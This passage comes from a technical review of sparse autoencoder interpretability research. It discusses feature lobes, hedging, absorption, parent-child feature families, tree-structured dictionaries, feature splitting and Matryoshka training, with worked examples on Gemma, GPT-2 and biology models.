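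This fills a gap in Elhage and colleagues' account. In their toy models, correlated features took similar directions only when dimensions ran short, and merged into a single direction when dimensions ran out. Real text has far more correlated concepts than a model has dimensions, so such shortages may be the usual case.

The networks in this experiment do not predict the next word, and no part of them specialises in code or dialogue, yet words that appear in the same passages still end up with similar directions. Any network that compresses ordinary text under these conditions should therefore show a match between lobes and directions, so the match is not good evidence that Gemma has specialised regions. However, the networks are very simple, and Prieto and colleagues have not shown that the clusters in a full language model arise in the same way.

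### The dictionary may add to the match

Prieto and colleagues attribute the pattern to the language model, but the autoencoder could also create some of it, because Li and colleagues took both the lobes and the directions from the same dictionary. A feature fires when the activation is aligned closely enough with its encoder direction, which often resembles its decoder direction. Two features with similar directions will then respond to similar activations and tend to fire in the same documents. This is only a tendency, since Suvorikova and colleagues proved that co-firing and direction can be completely unrelated.

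*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an autoencoder with too few features mixes correlated concepts. In the paper's simplest case, the autoencoder had a single feature and the data contained two concepts with perpendicular directions, the second of which appeared only when the first did. A feature for the first concept alone would have been best for a human reader, but training produced a direction that also included the second, at about a quarter of the strength of the first, because this lowered the reconstruction error. When the concepts tended not to appear together, the feature included a negative amount of the second.

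Hedging of this size could produce lobes that match directions even if the model's own directions were all perpendicular. Suppose a dictionary has features for loops and for semicolons, but none for code in general. If both features absorb the code direction at quarter strength, their cosine rises from 0 to about 0.06. That is small, but random directions in Gemma's space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in absolute value. The task would be even easier for a classifier, because every code feature would have a component of about 0.24 along one shared direction, more than ten times what a random direction would have. Features for ordinary English would be pushed the other way, since English prose and code tend not to appear together.

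Nobody has measured how much of the lobe result comes from hedging, but hedging has been found in other dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model. Chanin and colleagues tested dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 new features to each dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the existing directions moved along the new ones. Without hedging, the existing directions should have moved no further than along random directions. The movement was largest in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer and fell considerably as the dictionaries grew, but it did not disappear at any size. The dictionary used to find the lobes has about 16,000 features, which is within the range they tested.

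The sparsity setting can have a similar effect. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), features mixed several concepts when L0 was too high or too low, and the average cosine between features was lowest at the correct value. The correct L0 for Gemma is unknown. The training method also matters. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), standard autoencoders push all features towards right angles, while a version that selects features one at a time can keep closely aligned features as long as they do not fire on the same input. One easy check would be to repeat the lobe tests with other dictionaries for the same layer, such as the one with an L0 of 176 that Li and colleagues used elsewhere in their paper. If the match were equally strong across several settings, mixing by the autoencoder would be a less likely explanation.

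### Evidence from other models

Nobody seems to have repeated the lobe tests on another language model in published work, and the closest results are mixed. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) studied features that respond to informal language in several languages. Their decoder directions were closer to one another than to those of 1,000 randomly chosen features, particularly in the deeper of the two layers studied. Randomly chosen features had an average cosine of almost exactly zero. This supports a link between shared use and direction, but only for one small group of features that the researchers selected for what they respond to.

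*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the image model DINO, found less evidence that features that fire together point in similar directions. Some of the feature directions in its dictionary form tight clusters, but patterns of joint firing explain this structure only weakly. When the researchers mapped the directions and drew links between the features that most often fire together, the links spread across the whole map and showed no clear modules.

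### An atlas of two biology models

The largest comparison outside language comes from Kendiukhov's study of Geneformer and scGPT, a similar model. Both learned from the gene activity of roughly 30 million single cells. Each input position holds a gene instead of a text token. Kendiukhov trained a dictionary for every layer, which produced 82,525 working features across Geneformer's 18 layers and 24,527 across scGPT's 12. About half of the Geneformer features and a third of the scGPT features matched an entry in at least one database of known biology.

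To group the Geneformer features, Kendiukhov recorded which ones fired at the same position, across about four million positions from 2,000 cells of a single cell line. He then built a graph by linking pairs with significantly high pointwise mutual information, and used the Leiden algorithm to divide it into groups. This produced 141 groups in Geneformer and 76 in scGPT. These totals cover all layers, and similar groups may recur from layer to layer. By layer 11 of Geneformer, the groups correspond less to basic machinery such as the cell cycle and more to broad activities, including cell movement and the response to stress.

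Kendiukhov calls these groups modules. Like lobes, they are defined only by which features fire together, but at the same position rather than within a 256-token window. Features in the same module barely point in more similar directions than other features do. A UMAP plot of the decoder directions was a shapeless cloud, and cosines between features in the same module averaged only 0.075 standard deviations higher than those between features in different modules. With a difference that small, a random pair from the same module has a higher cosine than a random pair from different modules about 52% of the time.

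The two results could be closer than they seem, even though this looks like a clear failure to replicate the lobes. If Gemma's lobes differed along a single direction, by just enough for a classifier to identify 80% of features correctly, and the feature directions were otherwise random, cosines within a lobe would exceed cosines between lobes by less than 0.05 standard deviations. That is smaller than Kendiukhov's figure. A classifier can detect such a slight shift by combining thousands of features, but the shift is barely visible when features are compared in pairs. The window may also explain part of the difference. Two features with nearly the same direction are of little use to an autoencoder at the same position, but they can easily fire at different positions in the same block. Running the classifier test on Geneformer would show whether the models differ.

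Kendiukhov also tested the causal effects of individual features. For each of 50 features with a known biological theme in layer 11 of Geneformer, Kendiukhov set the feature to zero and measured how much the model's output changed for the theme's genes and for all other genes. The median change was 2.36 times larger for the theme's genes, and for six features it was more than ten times larger, so individual features have fairly specific effects. The same test on scGPT found no such specificity, with a median ratio of 0.98, but it replaced every gene's measured activity with the same number, so it is weak evidence about the model. Kendiukhov did not remove whole groups, so it is unknown whether any of the 141 groups acts as a unit.

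The results were much poorer for regulation, meaning which genes control which others. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time, including 48 genes for transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on or off. Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of 100 cases, but the features that changed matched the transcription factor's known targets in only 3 of 48. Training the dictionary on a wider range of tissues raised this to 5 of 48, but none of the original three was among the five, which suggests that most or all of these matches are noise.

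Kendiukhov concludes that the model has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which others. The first claim is well supported. The second is plausible, but the test had limited power to detect regulatory knowledge. Interventions changed only 2.5 features on average, which leaves little to compare with a list of known targets, and the database of those targets is far from complete.

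## Do features form families with a general parent and specific children?

Unlike a lobe, a feature family is ordered from general to specific. For example, a feature for machine learning could be the parent of features for transformers and Gaussian processes. If most features belonged to families, a person could explore a dictionary by starting with the general features and moving to their children, instead of reading it one feature at a time.

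Charles O'Neill, Christine Ye and colleagues introduced the term in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK dictionaries on embeddings of abstracts from about 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers. An OpenAI model had turned each abstract into a single list of 1,536 numbers, so two features co-occur here when they fire on the same abstract.

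### The spanning-tree method

The method starts with features whose firings a language model can predict well from a short description. For each pair, it computes the probability that one feature fires on an abstract given that the other does, and discards values below 0.1. From the remaining links it builds a maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the greatest total weight that connects the features without forming a loop. Each link then becomes an arrow from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. A feature with no incoming arrow is a root, and a family is a root plus every feature reachable from it along the arrows. The method then removes the parents, rebuilds the tree and searches again, for three rounds in all, which uncovers narrower families beneath the broad ones. If two families overlap heavily, it keeps only one.

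Suppose a parent P fires on 1,000 abstracts, a child A on 100 and a child B on 80. A fires with P on 95 abstracts, B fires with P on 76, and A and B fire together on 4. Dividing by each child's total gives a score of 0.95 for both A with P (95/100) and B with P (76/80). The scores between A and B are 0.04 and 0.05, so the threshold removes that link. The tree keeps the arrows from P to A and from P to B, and the three features form a family. After the method removes P, nothing connects A and B, so the search ends unless one of them has children of its own.

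Dividing by the parent's total gives 95/1,000 and 76/1,000, both below 0.1, so the method misses the family. To find broad parents, it has to divide by the rarer feature's total.

The method also returns a tree for any data. If A and B often fired together as well, the method would drop the weakest of the three links and still report a family. Finding families in its output therefore proves little, so the evidence has to come from the families' properties.

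### What the abstracts showed

The families were small, with a median of 5 to 7 features. To check whether a family had a common meaning, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write one description of the whole family and use it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. They called a family clean if the predictions scored at least 0.8 on two measures of accuracy. Low-scoring families seemed mostly spurious.

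| Abstracts | Features in dictionary | Firing per abstract | Median family size | Parent-child ratio | Block ratio | Features in a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 3,072 | 16 | 6 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 36% |
| Astronomy | 6,144 | 32 | 6 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 31% |
| Astronomy | 9,216 | 64 | 7 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 24% |
| Computer science | 3,072 | 16 | 5 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 23% |
| Computer science | 6,144 | 32 | 5 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 30% |
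| Computer science | 9,216 | 64 | 7 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 41% |

The parent-child ratio compares how often children fire with their parent and how often they fire with one another. In the worked example it is about 21, because the children share an average of 85.5 abstracts with the parent and 4 with one another. The astronomy ratios of 7 to 12 fit a shared parent whose children rarely fire together. The computer science ratios are much lower, and in the largest dictionary the children fired with one another almost as often as with the parent.

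Even the astronomy ratios are less impressive than they look, because the formula appears to use raw counts and a parent always fires more often than its children. If the three features in the example fired independently, the ratio would still be about 11. The children are not mutually exclusive either. If A and B fired independently across the 272,000 abstracts, the expected number on which both fire would be about 0.03, but they fire together on 4, more than a hundred times as many. They fire together less often than chance only within the 1,000 abstracts on which the parent fires, where the expected number is about 7.

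The block ratio compares co-occurrence within families to co-occurrence between them. It is well above 1 in the smaller dictionaries but falls to about 2 in the largest ones. The largest dictionaries also have four times as many features firing on each abstract as the smallest, so it is unclear whether size or density weakens the pattern. When co-occurrence is weighted by firing strength, the ratio in computer science is 0.89 and 1.07 in the two smaller dictionaries, which means no block structure, and 2.57 in the largest. The researchers also searched the decoder directions for blocks and found none.

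Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) only suggested that families exist when they presented this work at a workshop as *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*. Their numbers support that cautious wording, but come from text-embedding models, which summarise a whole text for purposes such as search. A family in such a model may reflect which subjects tend to appear in the same paper, and may have no counterpart among the token-by-token features of a language model.

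### Steering a whole family

O'Neill and colleagues also tried to steer literature searches. They lowered one feature in the embedding of a query, raised another, and ran the search again. A language model then had to identify the changed features from the two sets of results. When both methods moved the query equally far from the original, changing features worked better than asking a language model to rewrite the query.

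Changing every member of a family by the same amount was about as accurate as changing a single feature, but it beat rewriting only when the researchers turned families down rather than up. O'Neill and colleagues suggest, sensibly, that this is because removing a subject means removing all its special cases, whereas a search for machine learning in general does not need to mention every kind at once.

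This experiment shows that families are useful for controlling search, but it cannot show that they are modules. Raising a feature here amounts to adding its decoder direction to the finished embedding, so the change from a family is the sum of the changes from its members, with no later layer where they could interact. The researchers also did not compare families with random sets of features or with the parent alone.

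*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), which studies features built from groups of neurons, uses a more informative test. It activates each parent and each child separately, then measures how many of the words that become more likely under the children also become more likely under the parent. It uses random lower-level features for comparison. The same test would work for families in a language model's dictionary.

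### Why covering a child's firings is not enough

The spanning-tree method relies on parent features firing where their children fire. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) calls this property activation coverage and argues that a real parent must have it, but many false parents do too.

The main counterexample comes from a dictionary for GPT-2 small. One feature fires mostly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Another fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". Coverage makes the political feature a child of the time feature because the time feature also fires on party names, but only weakly. A method that treats every firing above zero as equal cannot distinguish these weak firings from strong ones.

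Very frequent features cause a related problem. Cao and colleagues found one that fires on 20% of tokens and has no recognisable meaning, yet it covers every firing of many narrower features. Even if it fired at random, it would cover about 20% of any other feature's firings, which is twice the threshold O'Neill and colleagues used. In their dictionaries the average feature fires on less than 1% of abstracts, so only unusually frequent features could cause this error.

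Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. It requires both features to help represent the child's concept:

S(p, c) = min(d\* · d_c, d\* · d_p)

Here d_p and d_c are the decoder directions of the parent and child, and d\* is the direction of the child's concept. The researchers estimate d\* by training a linear classifier to separate the tokens on which the child fires from all others. Suppose the direction for "corgi" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of equal length, one for "dog" and one for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Each then has a cosine of 0.71 with "corgi", and the pair scores 0.71. The time feature contributes almost nothing to the direction for party names, so this pair scores close to zero.

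Coverage is still needed alongside the new reconstruction condition. The classifier for a feature that fires on "Monday" matched a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" better than it matched the time feature. Under the reconstruction condition alone, the prefix feature would have been the parent, even though it does not cover the uses of "Monday".

The corgi example also shows why families are hard to find from decoder directions. A child that adds only what its parent lacks can be perpendicular to it. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average absolute cosine was 0.060 in an ordinary TopK dictionary and 0.044 in a Tree SAE, compared with about 0.03 for random directions in a space of that size, so a search for neighbouring directions would miss many of these pairs.

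The condition is an improvement, but it still tests the dictionary more than the model. The classifier learns from the child's firings, so d\* also depends on what the autoencoder learned. A high score means that the parent and child are related in meaning, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the general concept when it represents the specific one.

### Training a dictionary to hold a hierarchy

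Researchers can also build parents and children into the dictionary from the start. The idea is older than sparse autoencoders, and *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) traces it to work by Jenatton and colleagues on tree-structured sparse coding. Recent versions differ mainly in how strictly they tie a child to its parent.

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) give every general feature its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 child features. This dictionary runs only when the parent fires, and at most one child fires with it. The design follows a finding by Park and colleagues that language models represent "corgi" as "dog" plus a corgi-specific part, which lies in a small subspace shared by the dog breeds. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the new design reconstructed activations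 better than a standard TopK dictionary with little extra computation, and its features were at least as easy to interpret. In one family, a parent for marriage had separate children for divorce and engagement.

The better reconstruction shows that the design is efficient, but it is weak evidence for a hierarchy. Each active parent can add another direction through its child, and this extra capacity should improve reconstruction even if the children are unrelated to the parent's meaning. Park and colleagues' result is more relevant because it concerns the model's own representations.

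In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train four dictionaries together, ranging in size from 2,048 to 16,384 features. Each feature in a larger dictionary takes the most similar feature in the next smaller one as its parent, except for the 20% with the weakest matches, which have no parent. Training penalises the difference between a parent's contribution to the reconstruction and the sum of its children's contributions. It also sometimes replaces the parent's contribution with that sum, so that the two become interchangeable.

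On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the parent was active in 77% of the cases where a child fired, compared with 66% when Luo and colleagues trained the four dictionaries separately and matched their features afterwards. Reconstruction hardly changed, and the larger dictionaries showed less absorption, in which a parent fails to fire when a specific child does. The result was much weaker on Qwen3-4B, where the figures were 35% and 31%. Forcing every feature to have a parent also made the parents poorer summaries of their children.

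The 66% is arguably more interesting than the 77%, because the separate training did not reward such links. It is far above chance, since an average feature in these dictionaries fires on at most about 2% of tokens. However, some of the overlap is there because Luo and colleagues chose each parent for its similar encoder direction, and features with similar encoder directions tend to respond to the same activations.

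In the Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues, as in the design by Muchane and colleagues, a child can fire only when its parent does, because a gate otherwise sets it to zero. The training loss measures how well the general features reconstruct the activation on their own, and again after each level of children is added. Training also moves children that never fire to parents whose inputs the dictionary reconstructs badly. On GPT-2 small, this produced considerably more parent-child pairs that met both conditions than ordinary TopK training or Matryoshka training, which makes nested parts of a dictionary work on their own. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time. The rigid structure also left more features that never fire, and some parent-child pairs still failed the reconstruction condition.

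### Is a built-in tree evidence of a tree in the model?

The gate in a Tree SAE guarantees perfect coverage even if the parent and child are unrelated, so coverage alone is not evidence that they are related. The reconstruction condition is more informative, but training also pushes features towards meeting it. A direct control would be to train the same design on data without a hierarchy and count how many pairs still pass.

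Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a related check on artificial data with a known structure in *When Trees Are Not Enough*. There were 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child could be active only if all its parents were. The Tree SAE and the design by Luo and colleagues each identified the correct parent for only two of the eight single-parent features. Neither could recover any of the eight pairs of parents, because a tree allows only one parent per feature.

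The single-parent failures are harder to excuse. The design by Luo and colleagues recovered 23 of the 24 features and explained 99% of the variance, but got most of the relationships wrong. An ordinary dictionary recovered all 24 features without any tree. Good features and good reconstruction therefore don't guarantee correct links between the features.

Shen and colleagues propose a dictionary in which a feature can have any number of parents, including none. For each child, the method compares whole sets of possible parents. It accepts a set if the parents fire together on most of the child's firings, if their contributions add up to roughly the child's, and if the child still improves the reconstruction. The resulting links then guide further training. The method recovered all 24 sets of parents in artificial data. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, it left 65% of features completely isolated,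 and 24% of the features with any parent had more than one.

If those proportions are roughly right, most features belong to no family, and a tree misrepresents many of the rest. However, some of the groups in which a child has several parents may not be families in the usual sense. For example, a feature for appellants in lawsuits has three parents: features for appeals in court, forms of the word "appeal", and parties to a lawsuit. The child fires on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three parents fire. It resembles the "blue square" feature that Leask and colleagues describe, which merely indicates that several simpler features are present together.

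Shen and colleagues also ran three checks on the parent-child links from several dictionaries for Gemma. The first two measured whether a link held up on new text and whether the child added anything to its parents. In the third, a language model that wasn't told which method had produced the link judged whether the relationship made sense. About 70% of the links from their own method passed all three, compared with 51% for the design by Luo and colleagues, 41% for an ordinary dictionary with a graph added afterwards, and 19% for the Tree SAE.

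The first two checks may favour methods like their own. Shen and colleagues look for parents that resemble the child, whereas a child in a Tree SAE mainly supplies what its parent lacks. The judgement of meaning does not have this bias. Among links with a single parent, 69% of those from the ordinary dictionary passed that check, compared with 57% from the design by Luo and colleagues and 23% from the Tree SAE. In this comparison, building in a tree did not make the links more meaningful.

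Tests on image models support the same conclusion. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of dictionary on image encoders. They linked features by conditional probability, except in the design by Muchane and colleagues, which has a built-in hierarchy. In an ordinary TopK dictionary, about a third of the features formed sensible hierarchies, mostly with only two levels. In the built-in hierarchy, children were almost never more specific than their parents, judging by the similarity of the images that activated them. This result may not hold for text, where Muchane and colleagues found convincing examples.

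Some families do seem to reveal something about the model. Grandien and colleagues found a feature for "pool" in a Matryoshka dictionary for CLIP, an image model trained with captions. Its children responded to swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. These look different and rarely appear in the same picture, so CLIP probably learned from captions to place them near one another because they share a word.

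### Families related by rotation

Visual features can also form families without a parent. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has many features that detect the same curve at different angles. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) trains a dictionary to find such families, using 32 versions of each image made from 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip. The encoder receives only the activation for the original image, but the decoder predicts the activations for all 32 versions.

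Each feature therefore has a decoder direction with 32 blocks, one for each version. Rotating an image amounts to rearranging the blocks. Gorton compares two features by trying all 32 rearrangements of one of them and keeping the highest cosine similarity:

S(i, j) = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g(dⱼ))

Two detectors for the same curve at different angles can then score close to 1, even if their directions in an ordinary dictionary are very different.

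On a UMAP plot, the group crosscoder's features formed distinct clusters that largely matched families researchers had earlier identified by hand, such as curves, and divots and corners. An ordinary dictionary for the same layer showed some order within families but much less separation between them. The comparison is only visual, and it favours the group crosscoder because Gorton used plain cosine similarity for the ordinary dictionary, so only the group crosscoder could match features across rotations. Part of the clearer separation may come from the similarity score rather than the training.

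The method gives firmer evidence about individual features, because it records what happens when the image changes. Comparing the blocks within one feature's direction shows which rotations leave the feature unchanged. A curve detector matches itself only after a full turn, while a line detector does so after half a turn.

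## What happens to a feature when the dictionary grows?

The features available for grouping depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have one feature for a broad subject, while a larger one trained on the same activations may have several narrower features and no broad one. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

### One feature becomes three

Their clearest example is base64. The dictionary with 512 features had a single base64 feature. The one with 4,096 had the three features for letters, digits and encoded text, which together covered roughly the same tokens as that single feature. The one with 16,384 had many more.

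The letter and digit features supported nearly the same next-token predictions, but the digit feature supported digits much less. Neighbouring digits usually form one token, so one digit token rarely follows another, and Bricken and colleagues think this explains the difference. The feature for encoded text seemed to follow no rule until they noticed that it responded strongly to a string that decodes to six spaces. The examples that activated it most strongly contained readable text when decoded, unlike those for the other two features.

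Splitting can therefore uncover distinctions that nobody thought to look for, some of which matter to the model's predictions. For example, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose made the model more likely to predict general words such as "theorem" and "denominator". In the largest dictionary, a version for machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". The features did not form a neat tree, because some merged as well as split from one dictionary size to the next.

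Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. If so, dictionary size would matter less than it seems to.

### Why training rewards splitting

A small example shows where the pressure comes from. Let p be the direction for base64, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ the directions for letters, digits and encoded text. The four directions are mutually perpendicular and have length 1. Each base64 token has the activation p + c₁, p + c₂ or p + c₃, with equal probability. The table compares three dictionaries whose decoder directions also have length 1.

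| Dictionary | Features firing | Total firing strength | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad feature | 1 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| A feature for p and one for each c | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three features, along p + c₁, p + c₂ and p + c₃ | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

If the dictionary has room for only one base64 feature, that feature has to be broad. Once there is room for more, a dictionary that splits base64 into three narrow features does better in training than one that keeps a general feature, whether training limits the number of active features or their total strength. The general feature disappears, even though the model in this example represents base64 with its own direction. That direction remains only as a component of the three narrow features' directions.

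### Absorption leaves the parent with holes

Sometimes the general feature survives but stops firing in certain cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this absorption and proved that training rewards it. Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for the word "short", again perpendicular and of length 1. The second concept never appears without the first. Now let a number δ between 0 and 1 control how much of the parent's direction the child feature carries:

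| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | w₁ − δw₂ | w₁ |
| Child | w₂ | w₂ + δw₁ |

On the word "short", the activation is w₁ + w₂. The parent fires with strength 1 − δ and the child with strength 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

This is perfect for every δ. But the average total strength is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both concepts are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the parent is. The total falls as δ rises. At δ = 1 the parent is silent on "short", and one feature does the work of two. If p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, full absorption cuts the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as δ rises. With its length fixed at 1, the total strength on "short" would fall from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1, so the incentive is weaker but still there.

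Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four concepts. When the concepts appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one appeared only alongside another, training produced the pattern in the table. When the parent concept's strength varied slightly, the parent feature still fired, but at 0.22 where it should have fired at 1. Absorption also appeared under a variant of the TopK rule, which has no penalty on strength, because silencing the parent feature leaves room for another feature to fire.

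### The first-letter experiments

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used a general concept with a known right answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples followed by a new word, and trained a linear classifier for each letter on the model's activations at that word. They then checked how well the best-matching feature in each dictionary detected the letter, using Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 features.

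No dictionary's first-letter features performed as well as the classifiers. When few features fired per token, the first-letter features were usually right but missed many words. When many features fired per token, the first-letter features caught more words but also fired on wrong ones.

One dictionary for layer 3 has a feature that fires on most words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81. But it fails to fire on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature has a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's S direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. It fires about five times as strongly, though, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the activation. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature. After the researchers removed the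 S direction from the feature, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the S component of a feature that appears to represent only the word "short".

To measure how common this is, the researchers looked for words that the classifier identified correctly even though none of the main first-letter features activated. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other feature had a much larger effect on the answer than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the letter's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the classifier got right. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Shi and colleagues report that it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, with average rates of up to about 0.35.

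These rates are probably too low, because the count leaves out parent features that still fire weakly and cases where several features share the absorption. The method also works only up to layer 17, because the model then moves the letter information to another token. First letters are an unusually clear-cut concept, though, so the rates may not carry over to vaguer ones. Chanin and colleagues worry most about features for things like deceptive behaviour, where an unexplained failure to fire could do harm and there is no simple set of correct labels to check against.

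Ordinary splitting did less harm in the same experiments. For example, one dictionary had one feature for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. Anyone who found both could combine them, whereas the exceptions to the S feature can't be predicted from the words it does fire on.

### Small dictionaries make the opposite mistake

Choosing a smaller dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging, the mixing of correlated concepts in one feature. The same two concepts can show both errors. Give the dictionary only one feature, and let its direction tilt away from w₁ towards w₂ by an angle θ. On average, the squared length that it captures is

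p₁₀cos²θ + p₁₁(cos θ + sin θ)²

The error is whatever the feature does not capture, so the best angle is the one that captures the most, which satisfies tan 2θ = 2p₁₁/p₁₀. With the earlier probabilities of 0.05 and 0.20, θ is about 13 degrees, and the feature contains 0.24 of the child for every unit of the parent. This agrees with the value of a quarter that Chanin and colleagues found by training such an autoencoder in their later paper on hedging. A sparsity penalty does not prevent the mixing, because the child never appears without the parent, so mixing it in never makes the feature fire more often.

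Adding a second feature ends the hedging but makes absorption possible. If the concepts are merely correlated and each sometimes appears without the other, a second feature can be enough to recover both.

Chanin and colleagues also saw hedging decrease in a real dictionary. They added one feature to a dictionary of 8,192 for Gemma 2 2B and continued training. The new feature fired on web-page code that loads style sheets. The existing feature that lost the most of the new feature's direction fired on "rel", an attribute used in such code but also in other kinds of link. The "rel" feature had apparently included part of that direction because the dictionary lacked a separate child feature for style sheets.

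### Does splitting ever stop?

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that any dictionary must meet once small changes can no longer reduce its loss. For two features, the condition uses the relative strength of feature 2:

r = (strength − average strength) / average strength

This is −1 whenever feature 2 is silent. In a stable dictionary, −cos(d₁, d₂) must lie within the range of values r takes while feature 1 is silent.

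Suppose feature 1 is for dogs and feature 2 is for labradors. Whenever the dog feature is inactive, the labrador feature is too, so r can only be −1. The condition then requires a cosine of exactly 1, which would make the two directions identical. A general feature and a child that fires only alongside it therefore cannot both be in an optimal dictionary. Separate features for labradors and poodles can, because each sometimes fires while the other is inactive. If each is inactive at least half the time, the condition allows any angle between them. Absorption also eliminates the parent-child pair, by turning the dog feature into one for dogs other than labradors.

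Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on a dictionary for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs. Violations appeared on French, German and code, which differ from the training text, and tended to involve a parent and a child. The theory fits that dictionary well, but it covers only the standard penalty on total strength and assumes no limits on what the encoder can compute.

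Dorrell argues that features keep splitting as the dictionary grows. If two features fire on an activation, a single feature pointing straight at it can replace them with less total strength, just as 1.41 replaced 2 in the base64 example. With no limit on size, an optimal dictionary can have a separate feature for every direction in which activations lie from the decoder's offset. Only activations very close to the offset need no feature. Few real activations are likely to lie in exactly the same direction, so the dictionary would end up with nearly one feature per token.

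This is a serious problem for the conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features. The limit requires impractically large dictionaries, so it doesn't show how far splitting goes at ordinary sizes, but it does show that nothing in the usual loss stops splitting at the model's own concepts. Splitting is therefore not evidence against a hierarchy in the model, since the same training would break up a hierarchy if there were one.

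### Training on the model's output

If some splits only help to reconstruct the activations, a different training target should remove them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They fed the reconstruction through the rest of the model and trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activations. Because different internal steps could lead to the same predictions, they trained a second version that also had to match the activations in later layers. Both versions kept the sparsity penalty.

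They compared three dictionaries for layer 6 that disturbed the model's predictions by similar amounts. For each feature, they measured the cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The table gives the average difference from the standard dictionary.

| Training target | Features firing per token | Features in use | Nearest-neighbour cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation (standard) | 69 | 26,000 | – |
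| Predictions only | 28 | 22,000 | 0.166 lower |
| Predictions and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.04 lower |

Directions were thus closer to perpendicular when training focused on predictions. The features also suggested less splitting. The standard dictionary had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the dictionary that also matched later layers had features for "by" that fired in a broad range of contexts. But that dictionary had far more features for the token that separates documents, so its features were not always broader.

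The gap of 0.166 is less convincing than it looks because dictionaries trained only on predictions learned quite different features when Braun and colleagues changed the random seed. The version that also matched later layers was stable, but its gap was only 0.04. Cosine is also an imperfect measure of splitting. Among dictionaries of the same type, those with fewer features in use had closer neighbours, the opposite of what we would expect if more features meant more splitting. The experiment supports the idea that some splits matter little to the model's predictions, but it doesn't show what share of them do.

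### Matryoshka training

A more popular remedy protects the general features directly. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries, named after Russian dolls. The first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

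L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features and the sum runs over the five sizes.

Suppose the S feature is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" feature is only in a larger one. If the S feature fires on "short", the smallest dictionary misses w₂ and has a squared error of 1. If it doesn't fire, the smallest dictionary misses both directions and the error is 2. Absorption now increases the smallest dictionary's error by 1, which can outweigh the gain in sparsity.

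On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 40 features firing per token, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05. Representing each first letter took one feature on average, compared with three in the standard dictionary. But the dictionary explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Bussmann and colleagues also found that most of their quality measures held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, but often declined for other designs.

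The advantage was less clear in a test on a chess model, where the researchers had a list of features that a good dictionary should find. Matryoshka training did about as well as other methods when few features fired, and slightly worse when many did. The drop in absorption is evidence that the method fixes the problem it targets, but it doesn't show that the resulting dictionary is closer overall to the model's own concepts.

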